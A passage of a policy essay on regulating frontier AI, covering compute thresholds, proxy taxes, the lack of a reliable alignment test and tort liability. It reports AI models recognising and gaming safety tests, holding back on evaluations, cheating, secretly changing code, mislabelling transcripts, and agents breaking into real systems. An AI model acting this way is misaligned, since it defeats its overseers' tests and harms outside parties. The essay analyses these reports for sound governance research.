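| Ban on all models | 200 | 10 | 10 | 19 |
| Same threshold after the proxy drifts | 40 | 1 | −19 | 39 |

The threshold achieves 64% of the ideal gain. The missing 72 consists of 40 lost to the two dangerous models below the threshold and 32 lost to the harmless models above it. A perfect test would be worth 72 to a regulator that already had this threshold, so the regulator should pay no more than that to have one built. If the regulator tested only the 40 models above the threshold, as in Heim and Koessler's proposal to use compute as a first filter, a perfect test would add at most 32.

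Banning all models passes the break-even test, since 5% of them are dangerous, but it does much worse than the threshold. Only two of the 160 smaller models (1.25%) are dangerous, so extending the ban to them reduces the net gain by 118. A regulator should therefore apply the test separately to each group of models it is considering adding.

In the last row, developers have learned to build dangerous models with less compute. The rule still stops 40 models, but only 2.5% of them are dangerous, and the rule now does more harm than good. How soon this happens depends on how closely compute tracks capability.

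An imperfect test may be worth nothing. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), by Pauker and Kassirer, gives two threshold probabilities of disease for a doctor who has such a test. Below the lower threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing. Testing makes sense only between the two, where the result could change the decision.

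Suppose a safety test flags 80% of dangerous models and 30% of harmless ones, and the regulator uses it on the 40 large models. About 24 pass, of which an average of 1.6, or 6.7%, are dangerous. This is still above the break-even share, so the regulator should hold back all 40. If the test flagged 90% of dangerous models, the dangerous share among those that pass would fall to 3.4%, and the regulator could release them.

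### When nobody knows the size of the harm

The regulator may have little more than a guess at H, but it often doesn't need an exact figure. If B is 1, the threshold in the example is worth having if H is above 4, and extending it to all 200 models is worth it only if H is above 79. So two officials who estimate H at 10 and 70 should choose the same rule.

A small chance of an enormous harm can change this result. If the regulator thinks H is 2 with 90% probability and 1,000 with 10% probability, the average is about 102, and a regulator that decides by the average should ban everything. As H grows without limit, the break-even share approaches zero, so any chance of danger eventually justifies banning a model.

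But a restriction can also create danger, for example by driving customers to a less careful developer abroad. Suppose each harmless model stopped leads, with probability r, to the release of a dangerous model somewhere else. The threshold then gains 8H by stopping dangerous models and loses 32(1 + rH) by stopping harmless ones. If r is more than a quarter, the rule does more harm than good however large H is. When the possible harm is very large, whether the restriction is worthwhile depends mostly on whether it lowers the probability of catastrophe, and ordinary benefits matter little.

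### Precaution and the two kinds of error

A regulator without a reliable test can err by stopping a harmless model or by allowing a dangerous one. In *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, Kaivanto (2025) uses the losses from these two errors to analyse a long-running argument between people who mainly fear allowing dangerous technologies and people who mainly fear blocking harmless ones.

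Both sides of the debate over precaution have moderate and extreme versions. The 1992 Rio Declaration said that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The 1998 Wingspread Statement did not mention cost and put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. A 2002 formulation would stop an activity until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur. On the other side, a European industry group has argued since 2013 that officials should fully assess how new rules affect innovation. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, goes further and rejects the precautionary principle for AI.

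Kaivanto finds the moderate versions compatible because, under both, the regulator counts the losses from either error. The extreme versions in effect treat one error as infinitely bad. In the break-even test, an infinite H means stopping every model with any chance of being dangerous, and an infinite B means never stopping one. If both are infinite, the formula gives no answer. Standard decision theory rules out infinite losses because it assumes that people will accept some small enough chance of even a terrible outcome.

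With finite costs, Kaivanto's model gives a standard of evidence. Let p be the share of all models that are dangerous. The regulator should stop a model if the evidence about it is more likely to come from a dangerous model than from a harmless one by a factor of at least

((1 − p)/p) × (B/H)

In the 200-model example this is 19 × 1/20, or 0.95. Eight of the 10 dangerous models are above the compute threshold, compared with 32 of the 190 harmless ones. A dangerous model is therefore 4.75 times as likely as a harmless one to be above the threshold, and 0.24 times as likely to be below it. Since 4.75 is more than 0.95 and 0.24 is less, the regulator should stop the large models and allow the small ones, as the break-even test also implied.

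If the regulator has no evidence about individual models, this factor is 1 for all of them and the decision depends only on the costs. With H at 20, the regulator should ban all 200 models, since 1 is above the required 0.95. With H at 18, the required factor rises to 1.06, so it should allow them all. A 10% disagreement about the harm can therefore lead people to choose opposite policies, a total ban or no rule. Kaivanto predicts this kind of polarisation when people stop trusting the science. With a threshold that works as well as the one in the example, people who put H at 18 would choose the same policy as people who put it at 20.

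The losses also depend on the restriction. A reporting duty has a much lower B than a ban, and usually a lower H, so Kaivanto argues that we can't judge whether precaution is justified without specifying the restriction. Where a release can't be undone and better evidence may arrive, he adds the value of waiting for that evidence to the loss from wrongly allowing the release.

### Taxing a proxy

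A compute threshold treats a model just above the line very differently from one just below it, whereas a tax can rise gradually with the proxy. *The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies* (Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues, 2020) shows that, under certain conditions, the share of the ideal gain that such a tax can achieve equals the R-squared of a regression of the harm on the proxy. R-squared is the fraction of the variation in harm explained by the best straight-line prediction from the proxy.

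The ideal tax on each product equals the harm it does, so a tax based on a proxy is too high for some products and too low for others. If a tax is too low by e, customers buy too many units, and the excess is proportional to e. The net loss to society on each extra unit ranges from zero to e and averages e/2, so the total loss is proportional to e². The best tax on the proxy minimizes the sum of these squared errors, as an ordinary regression does when it fits a line.

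In a simple example, four products do harms of 1, 3, 5 and 7, and the regulator can see only that the first two products are small and the other two are large. A uniform tax of 4, the average harm, has squared errors of 9, 1, 1 and 9, which total 20. A tax of 2 on small products and 6 on large ones has a squared error of 1 for each product, which totals 4. The proxy removes 16 of the 20, so R-squared is 0.8.

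The share is a fraction of the gain from replacing the uniform tax with the ideal one. It excludes what the uniform tax already achieved compared with no policy.

The result holds only if the market is competitive and has no other failure, and the tax is right on average. The harm from each unit must stay the same when the tax changes, and sales must respond linearly to the tax. The errors in the tax must also be unrelated to how strongly customers respond to each price and to which products they treat as substitutes. If customers switch mainly between products with similar values of the proxy, R-squared overstates the share of the ideal gain, because a tax on the proxy does little to steer them. It understates the share if they switch mainly between products with similar errors.

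Two of these conditions look doubtful for AI. If developers respond to a tax on compute by training more efficiently, the harm per unit of compute goes up. They may also respond abruptly. In the 200-model example, suppose each model is worth 1 to its developer and each dangerous one does 21 of damage. Taxes equal to the average damage on each side of the threshold would be 4.2 above it and 0.26 below. All developers above the threshold would stop and all those below would continue, for a gain of 128. A uniform tax of 1.05 would stop everyone, for a gain of 10. The ideal tax would gain 190 more than the uniform one, and the proxy achieves 118 of that, or 62%, even though its R-squared is only 0.12.

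Where the conditions hold better, the method can show which flaws in a proxy matter. Jacobsen and colleagues applied it to American fuel-economy rules, which work like a tax on a car's fuel use per mile and don't account for how many miles the car will last. Fuel use per mile explained only 29% of the variation in lifetime carbon emissions between car models. Regulators also relied on an outdated laboratory test of fuel use, but this hardly mattered because the old ratings predicted the new ones with an R-squared above 0.97. Similarly, secure meters on AI chips would make compute figures more trustworthy, but would do little to improve a compute threshold if compute were a poor guide to harm.

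### Fuel taxes as a stand-in

Fuel taxes are probably the best-measured case of a tax on a proxy. Governments would like to tax each car's air pollution, but meters on every car would cost too much, and roadside sensors can't reliably identify which cars are usually dirty (Fullerton and West 2010, *Tax and Subsidy Combinations for the Control of Car Pollution*). Fuel is easy to tax, but some cars emit far more per gallon than others.

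Fullerton and West took 1,261 cars from a 1994 survey of household spending and used Californian test data to estimate each car's emissions from its engine size and age. They simulated how the owners would respond to different taxes. The best fuel tax, 29 cents a gallon, achieved 62% of the gain from an ideal tax on emissions. Adding subsidies based on a car's newness and engine size raised this to 71%. The fuel tax cut both driving and emissions by 29%. The ideal tax cut emissions by 43% while cutting driving by only 23%, because it affected dirty cars most.

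Knittel and Sandler (2013), in *The Welfare Impact of Indirect Pigouvian Taxation*, found a much less favourable result with better data. They used about 120 million records from California's smog checks, which record a car's emissions and odometer reading, and estimated how driving responds to fuel prices. Between 1998 and 2008, the best uniform fuel tax would have removed only about 30% of the welfare loss from local pollution, and it would have been too high for more than 72% of vehicles. The published version, *The Welfare Impact of Second-Best Uniform-Pigouvian Taxation* (2018), also puts the share removed at less than a third.

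Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the two teams measured emissions. Fullerton and West's estimates assign the same emissions to any two cars of the same age and engine size. The smog checks showed wide differences even among 2001 Toyota Corollas with the same engine. Averaging out these differences makes a proxy look better than it is, so the 30% figure deserves more weight.

Knittel and Sandler found that a tax that also varied by vehicle age would remove about 66% of the loss. Varying it by county too would raise this only to about 73%. A regulator may therefore gain a lot by taking one more well-chosen fact into account.

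The right level for the tax also depended on who responded to it. A 10% rise in fuel costs per mile cut driving by about 2.9% among the dirtiest quarter of vehicles and had almost no effect on the cleanest. The best tax was therefore about 50% higher than the average harm per gallon. The opposite could happen with AI if careful developers respond to a restriction and careless ones evade it. The best restriction would then be milder than one based on the average harm.

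Most governments rely mainly on another stand-in, limits on exhaust emissions from new cars. Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues found in *Regulating Untaxable Externalities* (2023) that emissions per mile from new American vehicles have fallen by more than 99% since the 1960s, and that the limits caused between half and all of the decline. The benefits of one round of limits in the 2000s and 2010s were 10 to 15 times the costs. But the limits largely exempt older vehicles, which produce most of the pollution, and they encourage people to keep old cars by making new ones more expensive. Registration fees based on the pollution from each age and type of vehicle would have gained about $300 billion more.

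### Making the same calculation for AI

To calculate an R-squared for compute, a regulator would need each model's training compute and expected harm. To express the result in money, it would also need to know how strongly developers respond to a tax. It can get the compute figures, at least from developers who report honestly, but expected harm is harder to measure. For common harms such as fraud, the regulator could trace incidents back to particular models and estimate the losses. For catastrophes, the recorded losses would all be zero, so there would be no variation for a regression to explain.

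Expert estimates could fill the column, but errors in them would distort the result. Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues show that random errors make R-squared too low. If half the variation in the estimates is noise, a measured R-squared of 0.3 means a true one of 0.6. But if the experts judge danger partly by compute, R-squared will be too high, for much the same reason that Fullerton and West's fuel tax looked so good.

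A clean record is also weak evidence. If none of n similar models has caused a catastrophe, the share that would cause one could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 200 models, that is 1.5%. If H is 10,000 times B, the break-even share is about 0.01%, and showing that the true share is lower would take about 30,000 models without a catastrophe. Even then, the next models may be more capable than any in the record.

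Rare catastrophes also concentrate the harm in a few AI models, which makes any tax that treats all compute alike less effective. Knittel and Sandler model harm with a lognormal distribution, a skewed bell curve. In their model, the share of the loss that the best uniform tax removes is the square of the ratio of median to average harm. For Californian cars, the average was about twice the median, which gives 23%, close to the 30% from their detailed simulation. If the average were ten times the median, the tax would remove 1%.

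A threshold with a low R-squared can still achieve most of the ideal gain. Suppose only one of the 200 models is dangerous, and the threshold stops it along with 39 harmless ones. The R-squared is 0.02, but if H is 1,000, the rule gains 961, or 96% of what a perfect test would achieve. For a rule that stops models outright, the regulator should rely on the break-even test, which requires an estimate of how many of the stopped models are dangerous.

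## The missing test: why regulators cannot yet verify that a model is safe

If a regulator could test each model, it wouldn't have to estimate how many of the models it stops are dangerous. But it lacks *alignment verification*, a test that would reliably show whether a model will act as its developers and users intend. Developers and outside groups already run many tests on new models, so it helps to specify exactly what a test must do before a rule can depend on it.

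### What a usable test has to do

Regulators need to know a test's error rate before they can rely on it. In the example with 200 models, suppose a test wrongly flags 30% of harmless models. It must also catch at least 86% of the dangerous ones before the regulator can release the large models that pass. To show this with 95% confidence, the test would have to catch every one of 20 models already known to be dangerous. Nobody has such a collection for catastrophic dangers. Researchers can train models with deliberate flaws, but a test that finds planted flaws may miss those that arise by accident. A legal ceiling on the probability of catastrophe has the same problem.

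**Resistance to adaptation.** The test must keep working after models and developers have learned what it looks for. Suppose it catches 90% of dangerous models, and then a quarter of the dangerous models learn to recognise it and behave well during it. The test now catches 67.5%, and the dangerous share of the large models that pass rises from 3.4% to about 10%. The regulator would see only that 25 models pass instead of 23, and could mistake that for progress.

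A safety test's result has to hold outside the test, where people use the model with real accounts, for longer tasks and alongside other AI systems.

To be useful to a court or agency, a test result needs a stated pass mark, evidence that officials can see, and a method that another tester can repeat. Without these, a licence based on the test would depend on which expert the agency believed.

None of the main kinds of evidence available in 2026 meets all four requirements.

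| Evidence | What it can show | Where it fails most clearly |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | The least that a model can do | Adaptation, validity outside the test |
| Behavioural tests | That a model sometimes misbehaves | Error rate, adaptation, validity outside the test |
| Interpretability | What some of a model's internal patterns do | Error rate, usable result |
| Written safety cases | Which assumptions the developer's conclusion needs | Error rate, plus the failures of the tests it cites |
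| Outside audits | Whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusion | Error rate, usable result |

### Testing what a model can do and what it chooses to do

Capability tests come closest to giving a regulator a number. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours. At that rate, a six-month-old result understates the frontier by a factor of about three.

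The number is also less exact than it looks. One of the measure's main authors wrote in January that many people overstate its precision (METR, 2026). Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that 64 of the tasks in the HCAST collection, about 34%, have public solutions, so models have almost certainly trained on them. METR drew on HCAST for its earlier figures, but it isn't clear how many of those 64 were among the 97 tasks it used. The latest figures come from newer and harder tasks.

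A model that fails a task may still be capable of it, because it may have lacked the right software or held back on purpose. To check whether OpenAI's GPT-5 was holding back, METR's *Progress Report* (2025) relied on an AI review of the model's written reasoning and on OpenAI's answers to a checklist. The review also caught the model cheating many times. Confidence in the score therefore depended partly on trusting OpenAI's answers and partly on being able to read the model's reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026), written for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

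Behavioural tests examine what a model does in a given scenario. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues tested frontier models as agents in high-stakes simulations and found four kinds of failure: secretly changing code, helping users commit fraud, mislabelling transcripts to influence later decisions, and coaching whistleblowers. One such failure is enough to show that a model can go wrong, but finding none is much weaker evidence that it is safe, because testers can't write every scenario and the model may recognise the ones they do write as tests.

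A model can also mistake the real world for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four security tests in which the company's Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. A regulator therefore can't tell from a test result alone whether a model misbehaved because it thought nothing was at stake, behaved well because it noticed the test, or would act differently in real use.

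### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research tries to get around this by studying a model's internal numbers. If researchers find an internal pattern that becomes active when a model recognises a test, they can suppress it and see whether the model's behaviour changes. This could help with dangers that don't show up in what a model writes. In October 2025, for example, METR (2025) thought Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 could in theory do significant "instinctual" misaligned reasoning (reasoning towards aims its developer didn't intend) that Anthropic's evaluations wouldn't make obvious.

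Researchers can explain only part of what happens inside a large model. If they search for signs of deception and find none, nobody knows how likely the search was to detect any deception that was there, and a court would struggle to tell a thorough search from a shallow one. Internal patterns may be harder for a model to disguise than its answers, but that advantage could disappear if developers trained models to pass the search.

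### Safety cases and METR's review of Anthropic

A written safety case combines all this evidence into an argument that the risk is acceptably low. The section on misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from some other kinds of misalignment. One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company has raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low" since its previous report.

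Laying out an argument in this way shows critics which claim to attack, but not how likely the whole argument is to be right. If the conclusion needed all eight claims, and each had an independent 95% chance of being true, the argument would have only about a two-in-three chance of being right. Some of Anthropic's claims support each other, so the real probability could be much higher. Nobody can calculate it, because there is no record of how often past safety cases were right.

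METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on October 20. The review was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and METR called it "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

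METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It found Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

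This is reassuring about the models of July 2026, but it gives regulators little help in judging later ones. The argument that a model is safe because it can't do much damage stops working once a more capable model can. METR had already relied partly on limited capability when it reviewed Opus 4 in 2025. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but found several of the supporting claims weak and gave weight to the weeks since release without a major incident. Such a short record is weak evidence about rare catastrophes.

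### What outside auditors can see

Better access makes an audit more informative. For its November review of a different part of the same report, METR saw extensive private data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

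The public can't check that judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that it wanted to remove information that could help other developers. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes one consequence: Anthropic's public report said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", while METR calculated from the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. A legal duty that began at 2 would have depended on a difference the public couldn't see.

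A law could give officials the evidence that Anthropic withheld from the public, but they would still need a way to interpret it. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine them.

Secrecy isn't inevitable either. METR ran a pilot audit of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and said that the redactions in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) hid nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted otherwise.

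### Why so little checking happens after release

One way to learn a test's error rate is to follow the models that passed. In the summer of 2026, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco argued in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* that AI governance neglects this step. They cite a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that tests before release have become increasingly sophisticated, while monitoring after release still lacks validated methods and even common terms. Regulators therefore have little evidence of whether a good score before release predicts safety afterwards.

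Their wider argument starts from the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that people who know how they will be assessed work towards the measure instead of the goal behind it. Volkswagen's engineers did this when they wrote software that detected emissions tests and reduced the car's emissions only during them. Gasser and his co-authors think AI makes the problem worse because a model can adapt to a test without anyone telling it to. They also say that benchmarks feed directly into what a model learns to maximise. That is too strong for tests that developers keep out of training, although they may still use the scores to choose between versions of a model.

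Under one proposal, every major evaluation framework would expire unless someone shows that it still works, and several evaluators with different incentives would check whether scores still track what they are supposed to measure. The EU's AI Act already requires some monitoring and incident reporting for high-risk systems, but the proposal's proponents warn that monitoring can lose its value in the same way as a test.

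Even a developer looking for a known type of incident in its own records can miss one. Anthropic found three of its four break-ins by using AI to search about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth. That break-in happened in January, and staff found it in August while collecting material for METR. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other incidents as serious.

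When harms are frequent, as with fraud, monitoring can reveal those a test missed, but the first sign that a test missed a catastrophic risk could be the catastrophe itself.

### How much a partial test can support

Existing tests can still be useful for regulation. No industry has a perfect safety test, and regulators need only enough information for the decision they are making. If a capability test shows that a model is far too weak to cause a catastrophe, a regulator can approve it without knowing how it tends to behave.

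Capability tests can also help a regulator who is considering restrictions on closed models estimate how soon people could get similar abilities elsewhere. AISI found that the recent open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose weights anyone can download, match the hacking abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

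Behavioural tests have also given useful warnings. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the summer's security incidents partly to motivated reasoning and partly to models' willingness to do harm while pursuing a narrow task. Tests had already found both tendencies, and the company had described them in earlier system cards, the reports it publishes about its models, but this didn't prevent the incidents.

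A test can be good enough for one rule and too weak for another, so whether it is "missing" is a matter of degree and depends on what the regulator wants to do with the result. Suppose that, in the 200-model example, a test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. Of the large models that pass, 5.3% are dangerous, which is just above the break-even share of 4.8%, so the regulator still can't release them. The test also flags about 17 of the 160 small models, all of which the regulator had been letting through. Of those 17, 9% are dangerous, and holding back only them gains about 16 units.

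### Which failures may last

Some of the failures look temporary. Testers can replace leaked tasks with private ones, and legislators can give an agency access to evidence that a company won't publish. Common standards may also come, although AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes only voluntary work with developers that could later inform formal standards.

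Keeping capability tests hard enough will be a continuing expense. A task eight times as long as the current 27 hours would take a skilled person more than five working weeks, yet at the present rate models would catch up in about eleven months.

Adaptation may be a lasting problem, because any test that decides whether a company can sell its product gives the company a reason to tailor the product to the test. Interpretability might reduce the problem if researchers learn to understand the inner workings of models well enough. Known dangerous models will also remain scarce as long as the world avoids catastrophes, which is a reason to be cautious about any precise error rate for a test of catastrophic risk.

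Realism is the hardest requirement to meet safely. AISI gave AI agents internet access in a hacking test because a real attacker would have it, and in a small number of runs the agents acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened internet access, added live monitoring and resumed most testing within about two months. These changes make the tests safer, but limits on internet access can also make them less realistic. Testers also cannot responsibly give a model a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe just to see what it would do.

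## The missing price: why liability does not yet cover catastrophic harm

A regulator with a reliable test could decide which models to stop. Liability under *tort law*, the rules that make people compensate those they injure, leaves that decision to the developer. Because the developer has to pay for any harm, it has a reason to look for dangers and spend money on reducing them.

In Choi's model, a firm that had to pay for outsiders' losses as well as its own would choose the same deployment and defences as a regulator that controlled both. Nobody would have to work out the right level of defence for the firm, and a court would only have to measure the damage after a breach.

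For this reason, Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability "directly addresses the core policy problem". Weil, a law professor at Touro University, was responding to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see tort law mostly as a "gap-filler" until proper regulation arrives. Their disagreement depends largely on how much of the harm a developer would expect to pay for.

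### Shavell's four conditions

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell named four factors that decide whether liability will work better than safety rules set in advance: who knows more about the risk, whether victims would sue, what each system costs to run, and whether the injurer could pay.

Liability works best when the firm knows more than the regulator, because the firm chooses the precautions. AI developers do know more, since they have the training records, internal logs and unpublished test results. But as METR found at Anthropic, a developer can have all of this and still be very unsure what it means. The developer's information advantage is therefore a reason to use liability, but a weaker one than it would be for a factory owner with a familiar machine.

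A firm will also discount any harm that nobody is likely to sue over. Before victims of an AI system can sue, they have to learn about the incident, discover that AI was involved, and trace it to a particular developer. Tracing it is hard if a criminal used a model whose weights anyone can download. Each victim may also have lost too little to bother suing. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was easy to trace by comparison. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI said it learned what its agents had done only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The same complaint alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but won't give details of all the incidents it knows about.

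Liability is cheaper to run than licensing when accidents are rare, because courts act only after harm occurs, while a licensing agency has to examine every large model. An AI case would need expensive experts to establish what caused the harm. But even if a lawsuit over a $100 billion catastrophe cost $100 million, that would be only 0.1% of the damage, so running costs are probably the least important condition here.

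Shavell's 1983 working paper of the same title concludes that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment ought to be "directly constrained in important ways". For frontier AI, the best reason to agree concerns the remaining condition, whether those liable could pay for the harm.

### A firm that cannot pay

A firm is *judgment-proof* when its assets are smaller than the damages a court could order it to pay. For example, a developer with $10 billion in assets might have a model with a 2% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. Extra precautions costing $0.3 billion would reduce the chance to 1%.

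| | Society | The firm |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the catastrophe happens | $100 billion | $10 billion |
| Expected saving from the precautions | $1 billion | $0.1 billion |
| Cost of the precautions | $0.3 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Net gain | $0.7 billion | −$0.2 billion |

The firm doesn't take the precautions, even if it is certain that its victims would sue and win. In general, a firm with assets A gains from a precaution costing c, which reduces the probability of a harm H by Δp, only if

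c < Δp × min(H, A)

Here the firm would need assets of more than $30 billion. The formula also implies that the firm doesn't care how far the harm exceeds A. A safeguard that reduced the damage from $100 billion to $10 billion would be worth nothing to it. In the magazine Noema, Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. The compensation would bankrupt the developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy, and beyond that point the developer has no financial reason to prevent further harm.

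Richer developers have more to lose from liability. Google's parent company, Alphabet, could pay $100 billion in damages, so the prospect of doing so would give it a good reason to be careful. But a start-up could not pay that much, which makes the same dangerous project cheaper for it than for Alphabet. A rich company can sometimes get the same advantage by putting the risky work in a separate company with few assets. Liability could therefore move some of the most dangerous work to the firms least able to pay for the harm it causes.

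An optimistic developer has a weaker incentive to take precautions, even if it could pay the full $100 billion. If it believes that the precautions would reduce the risk from 0.2% to 0.1%, it expects them to save it only $0.1 billion. Underestimating the risk by a factor of ten weakens the incentive exactly as much as being able to pay only a tenth of the damages.

Developers have reasons besides liability to be careful, including their reputations and the risk that a catastrophe would harm their own staff along with everyone else. These reasons may be strong, but they don't grow with the number of strangers at risk the way liability for the full harm would.

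### Strict liability

Under the ordinary rule of negligence, a developer pays only if its victims prove that it failed to take reasonable care. *Strict liability* removes that requirement. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of a neighbour's escaped tiger and rubble from dynamite blasting. The tiger's owner and the blaster have to pay even if they took reasonable precautions, because courts treat keeping a tiger and blasting as abnormally dangerous. Weil wants courts to treat frontier AI development the same way.

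Strict liability would make claims easier to prove, since nobody has established what reasonable care for a frontier model is. It would also give a developer that can pay damages a reason to consider whether to build the model at all, because it could owe them even if it had been careful.

Strict liability does not solve the problem of firms that can't pay for all the harm they cause, and can even make it slightly worse. If the firm in the example has assets of $20 billion, the precautions reduce its expected bill under strict liability from $0.4 billion to $0.2 billion. That saving is less than the precautions cost, so the firm doesn't take them. Under a negligence rule that courts apply accurately, a careful firm pays no damages, so the same precautions save it the whole $0.4 billion and it takes them. This advantage disappears if victims can prove carelessness less than three-quarters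 of the time, which seems quite likely with AI.

### Damages for near misses

Weil's main proposal in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* is to charge developers for catastrophes before they happen. He starts from the problem that most of the expected harm from AI comes from events so large that nobody could compensate the victims. He would have courts add *punitive damages* (payments beyond compensation) when a smaller accident shows that the developer risked such an event.

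Suppose the firm with $10 billion also has a 20% chance of a near miss, an accident that does little damage but reveals the danger. The firm could not pay $90 billion of the damage from a catastrophe, which at a 2% chance is an expected loss of $1.8 billion. A court would have to charge $9 billion per near miss to recover this. If the precautions halve the chances of both a near miss and a catastrophe, they now save the firm an expected $0.9 billion on near misses and $0.1 billion on the catastrophe. The total equals society's saving, so the firm takes the precautions.

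The proposal depends on near misses being fairly common. If the probability of a near miss is below 18%, the right charge is more than the firm owns. The firm still takes precautions for fear of bankruptcy until the probability falls to 4%, below which it goes back to ignoring them. A model that behaves well until it causes a catastrophe would produce no near misses to charge for.

A developer might also prevent the near misses without reducing the risk of catastrophe. A $50 million patch that stopped the small accidents but left the catastrophe just as likely would save the firm $1.8 billion, and the public would lose the warnings those accidents provide. Weil accepts that this is a real problem. He would allow the damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the uninsurable risk, and he would have courts give heavy weight to how closely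 the two risks move together. The patch would then save the developer little, but a court would have to judge that relationship from an accident that never became a catastrophe.

Current American law is far from this. Weil's post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024) names two main shortcomings, the need to prove negligence and the tight limits on punitive damages. In 2003 the Supreme Court wrote that few punitive awards far above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. For a near miss that did $10 million of damage, an award of nine times the compensation would be $90 million, a hundredth of the $9 billion in the example. Weil says most critics of his proposals doubt either that AI could cause a catastrophe or that legislators would ever adopt the proposals.

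### Compulsory insurance

The law can require a firm that couldn't pay for the harm it might cause to carry insurance. The firm in the example would take the precautions if it had to carry a little over $20 billion of cover on top of its own $10 billion, and if the insurer charged it a lower premium for taking them. Without that discount, the insurance would give the firm no reason to be careful. The policy needn't cover the whole $100 billion, because these precautions are cheap for what they achieve. More expensive ones would require more cover.

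Weil's framework includes insurance requirements that scale with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities, according to a summary of his talk by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. Capability tests are the most usable tests regulators have, so a legislature could probably write such a rule now. It's less clear that anyone would sell the insurance, because an insurer has to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened and check whether the developer's precautions reduce it. That is close to what the missing safety test would do. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) cites a report that major insurers have been trying to exclude AI from their corporate policies.

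### Combining liability with testing

The same three economists had already studied how liability and testing might compensate for each other's weaknesses. In the first version of their paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) describe a developer who chooses how novel to make an AI product. A more novel product is more useful, but its harm to society is more uncertain. The developer suffers from the harm like any other member of the public but ignores everyone else's share. In a society of 99 households, it would therefore be willing to release a product 100 times as harmful as society would accept.

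The developer can first try the product on a small group, which reveals the harm exactly. The table gives the results for different rules.

| Rule | Novelty | Choice between trial and immediate release | Release after the harm is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory trial only | Wrong | Right* | Wrong |
| Regulator controls trials and approves releases | Too high | Right | Right |
| Liability up to the developer's revenue | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
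| The same liability plus a compulsory trial | Right* | Right* | Right |
| Unlimited liability | Right | Right | Right |

*Only where a trial is worth the delay.

A compulsory trial without liability fails because a developer that learns its product is harmful may still want to sell it. Requiring approval prevents that sale, but even approved products do some harm to other people. The developer doesn't count this harm, so it takes too much risk when designing the product.

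A trial corrects for capped liability by revealing harm before a product is released to everyone. If a product would earn 100 and has a 10% chance of doing 2,000 of harm, the expected harm is 200, so society wants a trial first. While the harm is uncertain, a developer whose liability is capped at its revenue expects to pay only 10, so it releases the product to everyone immediately. If a trial reveals the harm, the developer knows it would lose all 100, which is enough to make it withdraw the product.

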